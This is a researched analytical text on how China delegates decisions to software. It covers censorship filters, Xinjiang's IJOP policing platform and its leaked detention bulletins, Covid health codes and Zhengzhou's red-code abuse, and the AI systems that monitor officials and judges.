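Some apparent mistakes are deliberate. Around 4 June, reviewers delete even comments that praise the army for restoring order. Chen Lijia explained that the aim is to make people forget the event, so a loyal comment undermines that aim as much as a hostile one. An outsider counting wrongly deleted posts would have trouble telling errors from policy, and hidden removals are hard to count at all.

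### When a subject suddenly becomes sensitive

In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that the clip spread, the authorities asked media platforms to withdraw it, and online discussion of "150 years old" rose sharply before censors suppressed it. It also reports that when one WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality, the message vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague.

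As the episode illustrates, software can remove a subject almost everywhere, including from private chats, but only once the subject is on the list. Until then, it can circulate. A model could correctly interpret a joke about living to 150 but lack the information that the leadership now objected to it.

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, also describes an "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment say less or speak in code, so censors have fewer examples of open dissent to train their software on. Foreign posts are only a partial substitute, because people on Western platforms write about Chinese politics differently. During unrest, censors could face new slogans and more posts than their reviewers can handle. People protesting against Covid-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a keyword filter to detect.

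This argument is persuasive for new symbols, but less so for codes that stay in use. In 2015, posts that replaced sensitive words with homophones lasted three times as long as similar posts that didn't. By 2021 Baidu and Tencent were checking for such substitutes, and the trick had largely stopped working. Software could likewise find pictures of blank paper once somebody decided to ban them. The evidence for Law's hope that censorship will become too expensive is also thin, because the spending he cites, an estimated 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, covers domestic security in general.

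New rules reach the filters in several ways:

- The authorities order a removal, as they did with the band and the parade clip.
- Managers prepare for known dates and tell staff what to watch for. A former Weibo employee gave the Committee to Protect Journalists documents showing daily briefings on forbidden topics, according to CPJ's *Read and delete*.
- Reviewers notice a new phrase and report it.

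The authorities can also change the procedure. China Daily's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration ordered all platforms to make users label short videos before publishing them. The order followed a trial on 12 platforms and aimed to stop staged or misleading clips. Platforms had removed more than 520,000 videos in a related campaign since January.

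In all these cases, people decide what has become unacceptable, and software then applies their decisions to millions of posts. Chen Lijia could propose a phrase, but he never attended the meetings where managers set the strategy and could only guess how they dealt with the authorities.

### Delegation, or rules applied faster?

Censorship can look like the clearest case of delegation to AI in Chinese government. A filter can block a post in a fraction of a second, or let through one that nobody will ever check. Unlike Shenzhen's judges, human reviewers don't have to sign anything before the result takes effect.

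The opposing view is that only the application of rules is automatic. Officials choose the forbidden subjects, managers turn them into instructions, and software applies them, as clerks used to. The Party has given up no control over what people may discuss, and may have gained some, because a filter applies a new order at once and without the guilt Chen Lijia felt when he had to delete posts about the Zhengzhou floods.

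Applying a vague rule partly means deciding what it covers. A ban on "damaging the country's image" doesn't make clear whether a photograph of a flooded underpass is acceptable. If a classifier trained on posts about one flood starts blocking complaints about another, the ban has grown without anyone choosing to extend it. A manager might notice and correct this, but the people whose posts disappeared may not know there is anything to report.

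The companies have delegated a great many individual removals to software, while people still choose the subjects to censor. The authorities have little reason to object, because a wrongly deleted post does them almost no harm. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this means that the software's decisions are worth nearly as much to them as their own. The harm falls on users, who have no say in the threshold for removing posts.

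Automated censorship fits the idea that China delegates decisions to AI mainly in surveillance and enforcement, but the number of posts may be another reason. No workforce could read everything that a billion people write, and Hangzhou automated its traffic lights for a similar reason. Also, companies rather than officials handed these decisions to software, under a duty the state imposed.

The missing figures are the share of removed items that no person saw and how often reviewers reverse the software's decisions. Companies could probably calculate both, since systems like Alibaba Cloud's show the software's label and the reviewer's decision for the same item. A low reversal rate would still be hard to interpret when reviewers had only three seconds to check each item.

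## Policing in Xinjiang and the pandemic health codes

A computer error in policing or public health can do more harm than a wrongly removed post, because officials who act on it can take away someone's freedom. Two Chinese systems have restricted people's liberty on a very large scale. In Xinjiang, a police platform picked out people for officials to investigate, and officials sent many of them to camps. From 2020 to 2022, a coloured code on a phone determined who could board a train or enter a shop across the country.

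### What the Xinjiang platform flagged

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. After a series of deadly attacks on civilians from 2013, which the government blamed on Uyghur separatism and Islamic extremism, the Party began a "Strike Hard" campaign there. By credible estimates, officials held up to a million people in "political education" camps.

The campaign's main computer system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, built by a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. It gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019. The organisation had obtained a copy of the app that police and other officials use to communicate with the platform, and it hired Cure53,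 a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it.

The analysts had no password, so they could read the app's forms and source code but not its data. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) therefore grades each finding as proven, assumed or unclear. It lists as proven that the app records people's blood type and political views and receives data on their electricity use. It lists a feature for scanning book titles as unclear.

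According to Human Rights Watch, the platform alerted officials when, for example, a person:

- used more electricity than normal;
- drove a car or used a phone registered to someone else;
- had a phone, identity card or vehicle that went "off-grid";
- left their registered home area without police permission;
- stayed abroad "too long";
- was related to someone who had obtained a new phone number.

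The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. It listed some religious acts too, such as preaching the Quran without authorisation, but most of its criteria didn't mention religion or ethnicity.

Human Rights Watch concluded that many of the platform's functions were simple "if a, then b" rules. For example, if the person filling a car's tank isn't its registered owner, the platform sends an officer to find out why. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese classified documents, instead described a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement. Human Rights Watch had more direct evidence, but only about the app, because it had no access to the central system. In either case, officials chose what counted as suspicious, and a simple rule can produce a list of 20,000 names as easily as a sophisticated model can.

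### How a flag became a police task

An unusual electricity bill shows the steps:

1. The central system detects the unusual use and sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone, with the dates and meter readings.
2. The official questions the resident and picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation, farming or "no explanation".
3. The official records whether the police should investigate in depth, and why.
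4. The answer goes back to the centre. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks.

The official has a real choice here, but officers at checkpoints had less, because the alert could include instructions to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved about freely for a week after leaving police detention. Then, although nobody had notified him of any decision, an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Officers at the station told him that the list changed every day and that he had better stay at home.

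Officials assessed the people the platform flagged and decided whom to send to a camp. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 Uyghur detainees from part of Aksu prefecture. It found that police and other administrators made these decisions alone, although China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve an arrest. One woman was on the list because of four phone calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about a tenth of the cases, and alleged no violent act in any of those.

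### One week in June 2017

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, a set of leaked government documents. They include a manual for running the camps, which sets a minimum stay of one year, and four bulletins about the platform. The Party's regional command for the crackdown issued the bulletins in June 2017, and Zhu Hailun, Xinjiang's top security official, added handwritten orders to pass them to local Party and security chiefs.

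On 19 June, Zhu said that the region should push more data to the prefectures and track what they did with it. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that over the following week the platform sent local governments in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
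|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training", the official name for the camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put them under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given (the remainder) | 419 | 1.7% |

The remainder in the last row is unreliable, because the flagged totals for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than 24,412, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Excluding the 5,508, many of whom had moved away, died or could not be identified, officials dealt with 18,904 people and locked up 16,389 of them, or 87%. Even if officials cleared everyone in the last row, only about one person in 45 faced no measure.

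This is the closest figure to an override rate available for any of China's systems, and it is extremely low. Officials may have deferred to the software, or their superiors may have wanted mass detention and used the software to supply names. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that every locality had arrest quotas. Where there is a quota, the platform influences who goes to a camp much more than how many go.

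The bulletins also set a default for doubtful cases. The command's *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) concerns Zapya, a file-sharing app that 1,869,310 Uyghurs in Xinjiang had used in the previous year. The platform singled out 40,557 of them, about 2%, who had also been flagged for other reasons, such as a link to an unauthorised imam. Local officials were to investigate each one and, if they could not yet rule out suspicion, put the person in "concentrated training". They had to report back within three days.

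Kashgar prefecture had 15,635 names on that list, so it would have had to complete more than 5,200 investigations a day. If an official ran out of time to rule out suspicion of someone, the instructions pointed to sending that person to a camp. The official was then like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, with the platform as the subordinate.

The default covered other groups too. The command's *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) applied it to people from Xinjiang who had acquired a foreign nationality without cancelling their Chinese one. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) ordered checks on 4,122 people who had opened and closed phone accounts at least three times with the same identity card, and again set a three-day deadline for reporting any detentions.

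The platform's labels also affected how severe the measure was. Under Bulletin No. 14, officials were to choose among criminal detention, the camps, interrogation and surveillance based on how harmful a person's tags were, and extra tags could lead to a harsher measure.

### The cost of letting someone go

Officials sometimes cleared people. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), based on a leaked police database from Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, describes a young woman whom police investigated because a school friend had gone to study at Stanford. The police found nothing wrong and cleared her.

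In another case, police picked up a Uyghur man after the platform generated an order to investigate a WeChat group that offered free travel. He had never heard of the group, and police wrote that he behaved well and that they had no suspicion of him. They still confiscated his phone and had the neighbourhood monitor his household, apparently because of his sister's religious activities.

The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that officials also resisted the platform more quietly. When it first went live, the police and the village committee took away anyone marked as suspicious. Later, officials rarely marked anyone. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in the fields, wait for a yes and fill in the form. The official attributed this to conscience or exhaustion, and said nobody could have finished the checks by doing them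 properly.

Some people probably escaped detention because officials were deliberately careless. An official who wanted to spare a neighbour recorded a harmless explanation instead of disputing the platform's flag. To higher authorities, this would look like a completed check, so even perfect records would not show how often officials disagreed with a flag.

Officials had reasons not to disagree openly. The campaign detained officials it considered disloyal, and Human Rights Watch notes that failing to meet its demands was especially dangerous for cadres from ethnic minorities. Official reports credited the platform with helping to find disloyal Uyghur officials, according to Taipei Times (2018). Detaining a harmless person followed the default, but releasing the wrong person could make an official a suspect.

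Ryan and colleagues write that police had orders to follow the platform unquestioningly, even though early versions misidentified people. The bulletins don't quite support this, since they order officials to verify each name. But officials faced pressure to err on the side of suspicion. Bulletin No. 14 criticizes "mediocre handling" and describes people who are difficult to check as "risks within risks".

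Public officials and students had more lenient options that were not open to farmers. An official with nothing against him under the rules could clear the matter up with his employer and sign a guarantee. Students were to receive "criticism and education", with further action only if officials found a problem.

### China's reply, and the platform since 2019

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said there were no detention camps in Xinjiang, only vocational centres set up to prevent terrorism, and that trainees' personal freedom was fully guaranteed. It credited the centres with three years without a terrorist incident. The passages of this response that ICIJ printed don't mention the platform or its lists.

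The denial is hard to believe. Mulvenon found that the documents matched the templates for Chinese classified papers in every respect. Bulletin No. 9 also mentions "9.13", and the police app includes a crackdown code-named "913", aimed at people with forbidden software on their phones. Human Rights Watch had published that name six months before the leak, so a forger could have copied it. But a forger could not easily have also produced the app, the Aksu list and the Urumqi database, which all describe the same system.

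The evidence also weakens the claim about terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) compared files from about 1,400 Urumqi residents' phones with a police list of forbidden material. Of the more than 1,000 different files that matched, 57% were common Islamic religious materials, including readings from the Quran.

By 2020 officials were also using the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose politically reliable people for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. The company behind it also built a version for Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region farther east, under a contract worth 281 million yuan (about $43 million).

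The University of Oxford survey described the Xinjiang platform as still in use in September 2025. The same year, an Associated Press investigation carried by The Independent found that software from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, had tracked and graded almost all Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But the app, the bulletins and the Urumqi files all date from 2019 or earlier. It is not publicly known how many people the platform flags today or what happens to them.

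### Health codes

Hangzhou introduced its health code in February 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, through the payment app Alipay. Other cities and provinces soon followed with their own versions. A resident entered an identity number, symptoms and recent journeys. Software compared the answers with official data, such as records of infections and of travel from affected areas, and then displayed a colour. In Hangzhou's first version, the colours meant:

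- **Green:** move about freely.
- **Yellow:** stay at home for up to seven days.
- **Red:** quarantine for 14 days.

Guards at stations, offices, shops and housing estates checked the code at the entrance. The rules differed between provinces and changed often. By 2022 many cities also required a recent negative test, and people could lose their green code for missing one test.

A code could change colour without an official's approval. Someone whose code was green at night could find it red in the morning and be unable to take the bus to work. In late February 2020, an official in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, said that more than 50 million people there had signed up and that 98.2% of their codes were green. That left about 900,000 people without a green code.

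With that many restrictions, even a low error rate would confine thousands of people by mistake. They could appeal through the app or a city hotline, or ask their neighbourhood committee for help. Local staff could then check the facts and correct the colour, but the person stayed confined until they did. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that residents often could not find out why their code had changed, which made it hard to know what to dispute. The newspaper also found that the Alipay version appeared to send users' locations to the police.

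### Red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Many depositors lived elsewhere and had opened their accounts online. In June some of them travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. When they scanned the QR codes posted at the railway station or their hotel, their health codes turned red. They had no symptoms and had not come from an area with an outbreak. Some spent time in quarantine, and others had to go home.

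Then depositors who had never left their home provinces scanned pictures of Zhengzhou's codes that others had sent them. Their own health codes also turned red, which no infection could explain.

After an outcry that even prominent pro-government commentators joined, Zhengzhou's discipline inspection commission, the Party body that investigates officials, announced on 22 June that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code in the city and 871 had scanned one from elsewhere.

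The commission blamed two people for deciding this without authority. Feng Xianbin was a deputy head of the city's political-legal committee, which oversees the police and courts, and ran the "social control" department of the city's Covid command. Zhang Linlin led the city's Communist Youth League and was Feng's deputy in that department. They had told three others to make the changes, including a manager at a city data company.

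Feng lost his Party and government posts. Zhang received a serious Party warning and a demotion, and the other three received formal demerits. The commission announced no criminal charges and did not say whether anyone more senior had known. That omission matters because preventing protests is a "hard target" for city leaders as well as their deputies.

The depositors should have had green codes, but people overrode the software's correct result. The abuse was the human override, which is usually a safeguard against bad machine decisions. Because a colour took effect automatically, five people could restrict the movements of 1,317 others, most of them outside the city, without sending police. The guards who turned depositors away could not tell a false red code from a genuine one.

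The National Health Commission said that week that nobody may change a health code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. Zhengzhou may not have been the first place to change codes for such reasons. Xie Yang, a human rights lawyer, said that his code turned red in November 2021 as he was about to fly to Shanghai to visit the mother of a jailed citizen journalist. No official was publicly punished in his case. Unlike Xie, the depositors had the advantage of being numerous, and anyone with a phone could repeat their test.

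The depositors returned to Zhengzhou in July, and men in plain clothes violently broke up their protest. Within days the authorities began repaying the smaller accounts. National rules ended most health code checks that December.

### Automation and the chance of redress

| | Xinjiang platform | Health codes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | Sent tasks to officials and set off alarms at checkpoints | Changed a person's colour, and with it where they could go |
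| Needed a person | Any detention | Checks at the door and corrections |
| Room for discretion | Some on paper, but releasing people was risky | Almost none at the door, a great deal for whoever controlled the database |
| Route of appeal | No formal one | App, hotline or neighbourhood staff |

The health codes were much more automated than policing in Xinjiang, but their mistakes were easier to undo. In Xinjiang an official considered almost every case, and that official was usually the only person who could have stopped a wrongful detention. A flagged person had no lawyer or hearing and couldn't see the data.

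Much of the difference probably comes from who was affected. Almost everyone in China needed a health code, including officials, journalists and their families, so errors annoyed people whose complaints counted. The Xinjiang platform collected data on everyone in the region, but the campaign it served targeted Muslim minorities, and a Uyghur who complained risked more suspicion. The two systems also had different purposes. An epidemic control office gains nothing by confining healthy people, whereas Xinjiang's officials had quotas to fill in 2017.

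The health codes suggest that China also delegates decisions to AI outside surveillance and enforcement. They began as a public health measure and used simple rules, but for almost three years they automated a decision about people's liberty that officials would otherwise have made. Automation was attractive for its speed and scale, as it was for traffic lights and censorship, because no health department could have assessed 50 million people by hand.

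### Language models in police work

Since early 2025, many Chinese police forces have announced that they use DeepSeek or similar models. The University of Oxford survey reports that police use them to summarise large amounts of data, connect related cases and check files for missing evidence. Police in the south-western province of Yunnan use DeepSeek to predict where crime is likely. If it forecasts thefts around a shopping district during a holiday, they send more patrols there, so a wrong forecast of this kind mostly wastes officers' time.

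The system in Hubei, in central China, could affect individuals more. Police there combine their own reports with complaints to government hotlines and trending public concerns to find "hidden risks" and step in early. A resident who keeps calling about unpaid wages might therefore appear in one system as a person to help and in another as a person to watch. Under Xinjiang's rules, an officer could at least see that an electricity bill was the reason for a visit, but a language model's summary of a hundred reports may be harder to question.

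The police in Kunshan have more than 220 AI models. In one fraud case, their system blocked a transfer of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) within ten minutes and traced 87 linked accounts, and police arrested nine suspects within three days. The force says this would normally take five or six officers two weeks. Blocking a payment interferes with someone's property, and it has to happen before anyone can investigate properly. Unlike an arrest, it is easy to reverse if the transfer was legitimate.

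Some agencies want software to enforce rules directly. Ryan and colleagues found a 2023 procurement document from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, for a platform that would "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law" against illegal parking and street selling. The platform was also meant to raise an alarm when crowds gathered. They suggest it might issue fines electronically, but could not establish how it works in practice. They also warn that some of the capabilities they describe may be marketing or propaganda, because agencies and suppliers both gain by seeming advanced. They consider the use of generative AI in city surveillance to be still at an early stage.

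### Smart prisons

State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in China in August 2023. The basic technology tracks where inmates are. At Yancheng Prison, which holds high-profile prisoners, cameras and hidden sensors follow inmates around the clock, and a computer writes a daily report on each one. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial recognition roll-call that flags prisoners who seem angry, so that a psychologist can intervene.

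Newer systems are meant to predict how prisoners will behave. In March 2025 the prison service of Fujian, a south-eastern province, said it was using DeepSeek to link inmates' personal traits, communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments, and to recommend how to manage the inmates. The company Tipsoft sells software that scores inmates on how dangerous, vicious and difficult to reform they are.

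Officers can use these scores for reference, so formally they still decide how to treat a prisoner. Ryan and colleagues worry that prisoners will suffer for ordinary emotions. A file that records a man's anger every morning could count against him later, even if sending him a psychologist may be kind. None of the published descriptions explains how an inmate could see or challenge a score. An officer who ignored a high score would have to answer for it if the prisoner then attacked someone.

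The same companies often supply several stages of the justice system. iFlytek, the company behind Shanghai's 206 System, began as a speech recognition firm in 1999. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, had installed its language model, Spark. Police forces and prisons also use its technology. Ryan and colleagues report that the government wants data to pass smoothly between all these agencies. If that happens, a mistaken label from a police database could reach the prosecutor, the judge and the prison, and each might believe the label is confirmed because the others have it on file.

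## Systems that monitor officials and judges

Chinese authorities have built many systems to monitor officials and judges. Uyghurs, bank depositors and prisoners could do little about the software that flagged them, but officials and judges are better placed to resist because they control data that a monitoring system needs and can sometimes get the system switched off.

### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's internal control bodies developed an anti-corruption system that its researchers called "Zero Trust". Stephen Chen, in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (2019), reported that it could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases. It worked roughly as follows:

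1. The software combines records from different databases to map an official's family, friends and other contacts.
2. It looks for unusual events, such as a jump in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of the official, a relative or a friend.
3. It calculates the chance that the event involves corruption.
4. If the result passes a set mark, it alerts the authorities.
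5. Discipline officials check the alert and decide whether to pursue anyone.

Discipline officials trained the software by spending many hours labelling suspicious items in data, based on their experience of past cases. The software could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road that the government paid for.

According to Chen, Zero Trust had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012, for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, Hunan province, said that his office used the results only as a reference and that "the final decision is always made by humans". He said the main purpose was to "save" officials at an early stage of corruption. Officials caught by Zero Trust generally fared better than suspects in Xinjiang, where police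 had orders to send people to camps when they could not rule out suspicion.

Only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country, took part in the Zero Trust trial. They were mostly poor and remote, and one researcher said the idea was to avoid "large-scale resistance among bureaucrats". The Party and government had disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people since 2012. If the trial areas had 1% of those cases, or about 14,000, Zero Trust would have caught more than 60% of the offenders. That seems high for an experiment, so the researchers may have counted every case in which the system played any part.

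At least three places in Hunan switched the system off: Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua. A researcher suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". In Xiushui, a Jiangxi county that still used it, a discipline official said no one handed over data willingly but that people usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Some officials there also objected that no law or regulation authorised a computer to search such sensitive databases.

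Officials may have turned the system off because it was too efficient, a possibility raised in the newspaper's headline. But the software also gave poor explanations for flagging people, and a county with honest doubts about unexplained accusations, or about the system's legality, would have turned it off too. The local authorities didn't respond to the newspaper, and the researchers had an interest in defending their own project.

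### What discipline inspectors use now

The Zero Trust researchers saw little or no hope of taking the system nationwide. Monitoring software has since gained much stronger backers, including the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's top anti-corruption body, which now promotes a national "digital" supervision system. Its head, Li Xi, said in his January 2026 work report that algorithms should help inspectors assess leads, question suspects and review cases. He also wants digital supervision to constantly track officials' use of power and block irregular procedures.

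The published cases are mostly small. Lü Jingsheng collected several for a nationalist research platform in October 2026, and Cowhig (2026) translated them in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*. In Yuechi, a county in Sichuan, a platform flagged a nursing home for spending 20% more per very poor resident than the county average. Investigators found that its deputy director had fabricated care subsidies. In Xuyong, another Sichuan county, software that searched nearly ten years of data helped inspectors find 35 suspicious winning bids. The inspectors opened cases against seven people and detained one.

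Inspectors have also begun using language models. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025) reports that inspectors in Suihua, a north-eastern city, used DeepSeek to search old-age subsidy records and found three dead people still receiving payments. In Zhejiang, inspectors detained a state asset administrator named Feng Jiang in January 2025 after AI flagged several public tenders. Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off the people reviewing their tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

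Figures for how many flags produce leads are rare, but one exists for Jingmen, a city in Hubei. Its Party inspection office built 43 models, which flagged over 3,900 suspicious data entries and produced 85 leads, or about one for every 46 entries. In Xinjiang, by contrast, all but about one in 45 flagged people faced some measure during the week in June 2017 that the leaked bulletin covers. The comparison is rough, because a data entry isn't a person and several entries may have gone into one lead. Lü also chose cases that made AI look useful. Still, inspectors in Jingmen seem to have treated flags as reasons to look further, and to have dropped most of them.

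Inspectors choose what counts as suspicious. Gong, in *Empowering the High-Quality Development of Discipline Inspection and Supervision Work via Digitalization* (2026), writes that supervisors can set risk thresholds so that software warns them of a skipped procedure or an unusually fast approval. With a threshold of 25% above average, for example, the Yuechi nursing home would have escaped notice. Gong, a researcher at a digital supervision laboratory in Chengdu, also wants the algorithms to include the Party's political requirements and to be audited for bias and abuse. Li Xi called for strict control over who may approve the pooling and searching of data. If inspectors apply that strictly, a county office will need permission from someone more senior to run a wide search.

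Inspectors may lose some discretion themselves. Shi, in *Digital Discipline Inspection and Supervision* (2026), hopes that models will make investigators less dependent on their own experience. This may take a while. Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan (2026) found that digital tools often fail to become established in discipline work, partly because the tools' rules clash with how the organisations actually run.

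Xiong argues in *The Sword That Cuts Inward* that Zhejiang's anti-corruption system watches people who hold public power, not ordinary citizens. Such systems target officials, but they also search other people's data. Zero Trust searched the purchases of officials' relatives and friends, and Suihua's inspectors searched pensioners' records. Yang Weidong, a Beijing law professor, told China Daily in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (2026) that preventing the abuse of information is as critical as fighting corruption, and urged strict compliance with China's privacy law.

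### Warning a judge who departs from the average

Courts use similar methods to monitor judges. Article 10 of the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on AI tells courts to develop software that warns of "deviation" from the usual standards of judgment and looks for irregularities and corruption risks. The opinions class these uses as judicial management.

Suppose a judge drafts a five-year sentence for a theft when similar thefts brought three years on average. The gap exceeds the court's limit, so she gets a warning like those in Jiangsu. Article 10 doesn't specify what happens next, but the court's 2021 guidance on supervising judges covers cases that may conflict with earlier decisions. In such cases, a court president, vice-president or division head may ask the judge to reconsider and report back. If asked, she has to justify the five-year sentence, which she probably wouldn't have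 to do for a three-year one.

Under article 5, AI output is only a reference in both judging and supervision, so a warning can't by itself change a sentence. But it can make an unusual sentence seem not worth the trouble, especially to a judge with less than three hours per case.

These warnings could also narrow the range of sentences over time. Suppose past sentences average 36 months with a standard deviation of 8, and the court sets its limit at two standard deviations from the average. Judges can then impose 20 to 52 months without a warning. If they start avoiding the extremes and the standard deviation falls to 6, the range shrinks to between 24 and 48 months, although nobody has decided that 50 months is too long. A fixed limit, like Jiangsu's, avoids this problem, but it still discourages judges from departing from an unjust average.

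### A role in every verdict

In 2022 Xu Jianfeng, director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, wrote in an engineering journal that the smart court system now reached the desk of every working judge. Chen reported this as AI having a role in every verdict, and wrote that the system searched for similar cases, recommended laws, drafted documents and altered "perceived human errors" in a verdict.

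The first three functions give a judge material that she can reject. The fourth, altering human errors, may have meant routine corrections, such as fixing a wrong date, rather than software overruling her. A platform in Jiangxi automatically repairs routine errors and omissions in case data, and sends the judge daily reminders about any that need her attention.

Xu's article is therefore good evidence that the system was connected to every judge, but poor evidence that it affected every result. The connection matters for supervision because a system that sends judges advice can also record their work. A Chinese law professor in Chen's report warned instead of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital".

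### Supervision from above

Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that courts automate to strengthen supervision from above as well as to save time. The argument starts with a reform in 2015. Before then, a judge's decision in many cases took effect only after a court leader had signed it, and some leaders abused this power. The reform took the signature away, made judges responsible for their cases for life and required leaders to record any intervention. Judges became more independent. Leaders became nervous about intervening at all, even though the Party still expected them to supervise four types of case:

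- group disputes that may threaten social stability;
- difficult cases with a large effect on society;
- cases that may conflict with a decision of the same court or a higher one;
- cases in which someone has accused the judge of breaking the rules.

The intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan, built a platform to find these cases. It checks each new case against lists of criteria and sends any match to a court leader, who picks a response from a menu. The leader can read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge for a report or replace the judge. A leader who disagrees with a ruling cannot change it directly but can send it to a meeting of judges or the court's adjudication committee.

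The platform records the leader's choice and reasons, or a failure to respond. It can alert the next higher court. If a judge misses a deadline, the platform can freeze the case until a leader releases it. No person has to approve the freeze, so the court has delegated this small decision to software.

Jiangxi's high court introduced a similar platform across its province. The software checks for procedural errors at 41 points, and higher courts can use the resulting data to evaluate judges and their leaders.

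Papagianneas relied on the courts' own descriptions and made no claim about how judges behave once they have the software. The Jiangxi court admitted that some local courts hardly used its platform. Surveys of other courts have found leaders avoiding the duty to record their interventions, and a judge whose career depends on those leaders is unlikely to insist on a record.

Others see the same software as protection for litigants. Svetlicinii (2022), in *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system*, an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, says one of its purposes is to guard courts against corruption and other undue influence. If a shopkeeper sued a company owned by the mayor's cousin before the reform, one phone call to the court's president might have settled the matter. On a platform like Yibin's, the president would have to record a name and a reason, and a ruling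 far out of line with similar cases could set off a warning. Papagianneas also found that the duty to record interventions had by itself made leaders hesitate to intervene.

The protection is weaker when the other side is the government. Yibin's rules treat a case as sensitive if one party is a government department of the same rank as the court. If a resident sued the city's housing bureau, the software would therefore bring her case to the court's leaders. They might protect the judge from pressure by the bureau, or press the judge to favor it. A record of what they did would help the resident only if someone higher up objected to their actions.

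Chinese reformers don't necessarily see a conflict between fairness and efficiency. Papagianneas argues elsewhere that they expect automation to turn justice into a real science, and so make it both fairer and more efficient.

### Authority lost and authority moved upwards

People lose authority to software when its output settles a matter without effective review, which is the main risk with drafting tools. Monitoring systems mainly shift authority from junior people to senior ones, by showing the senior people what the junior ones are doing.

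Aghion and Tirole's model shows how large the shift could be. Suppose a court leader used to learn enough to judge one in ten sensitive cases (*E* = 0.1), while the judge always knows her own case (*e* = 1). The judge's view then prevails in 90% of sensitive cases. If a platform finds eight in ten of them for the leader to study, *E* rises to 0.8 and the judge's view prevails in only 20%. She keeps her authority over routine cases, which the platform doesn't flag. The model exaggerates the change somewhat, since a Chinese court leader can no longer simply overrule a judge, although a leader who can take the judge off the case may not need to.

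RSIS thinks that anti-corruption software could centralise power too.

Senior people can lose authority too. A Yibin court leader who declines to supervise a flagged case leaves a record of the refusal, while one who accepts the flag runs little risk. A leader with 50 flags a week may study only those cases, which will have been chosen by whoever wrote the criteria. Backer (2025) goes further in *Smart Court, Smarter Party*, arguing that a Party without digital skills of its own could end up partly steered by the systems it is meant to direct. This argument is theoretical, but Yibin's court could test part of it because its platform already records which flags leaders accept or reject.

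### How far up the monitoring reaches

The anti-corruption campaign reaches very senior people. In 2025 inspectors opened cases against 181 officials whom the central Party leadership manages directly, about one in 5,600 of the 1.012 million cases opened that year. The officials included Yi Huiman, a former head of the securities regulator, and a former Party secretary of Hubei, according to Yang (2026) in *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work*.

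The officials in the published AI cases rank far lower. The one partial exception is Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, who was sentenced to 14 years for bribery in August 2025. Investigators used data analysis to connect him with his associates, but they also worked through decades of his records, and China Daily's account doesn't suggest that they first suspected him because of software.

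Takshashila Institution's *Swatting Flies & Caging Tigers* (2026) describes the commission's January 2026 meeting as a move away from purely human-led investigations, towards algorithms that track money, shareholdings and family ties. This probably overstates the change, since China Daily attributes the proposal to analyse family ties to an academic, Liu Yi, and reports that Li Xi described algorithms as an aid to inspectors.

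None of the systems that officials have described monitors the top leadership. Zero Trust's designers kept it far from the centres of power. Top leaders would have to order any monitoring of themselves. The central commission reports to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and Xi presides when they hear its reports, according to the State Council of China.

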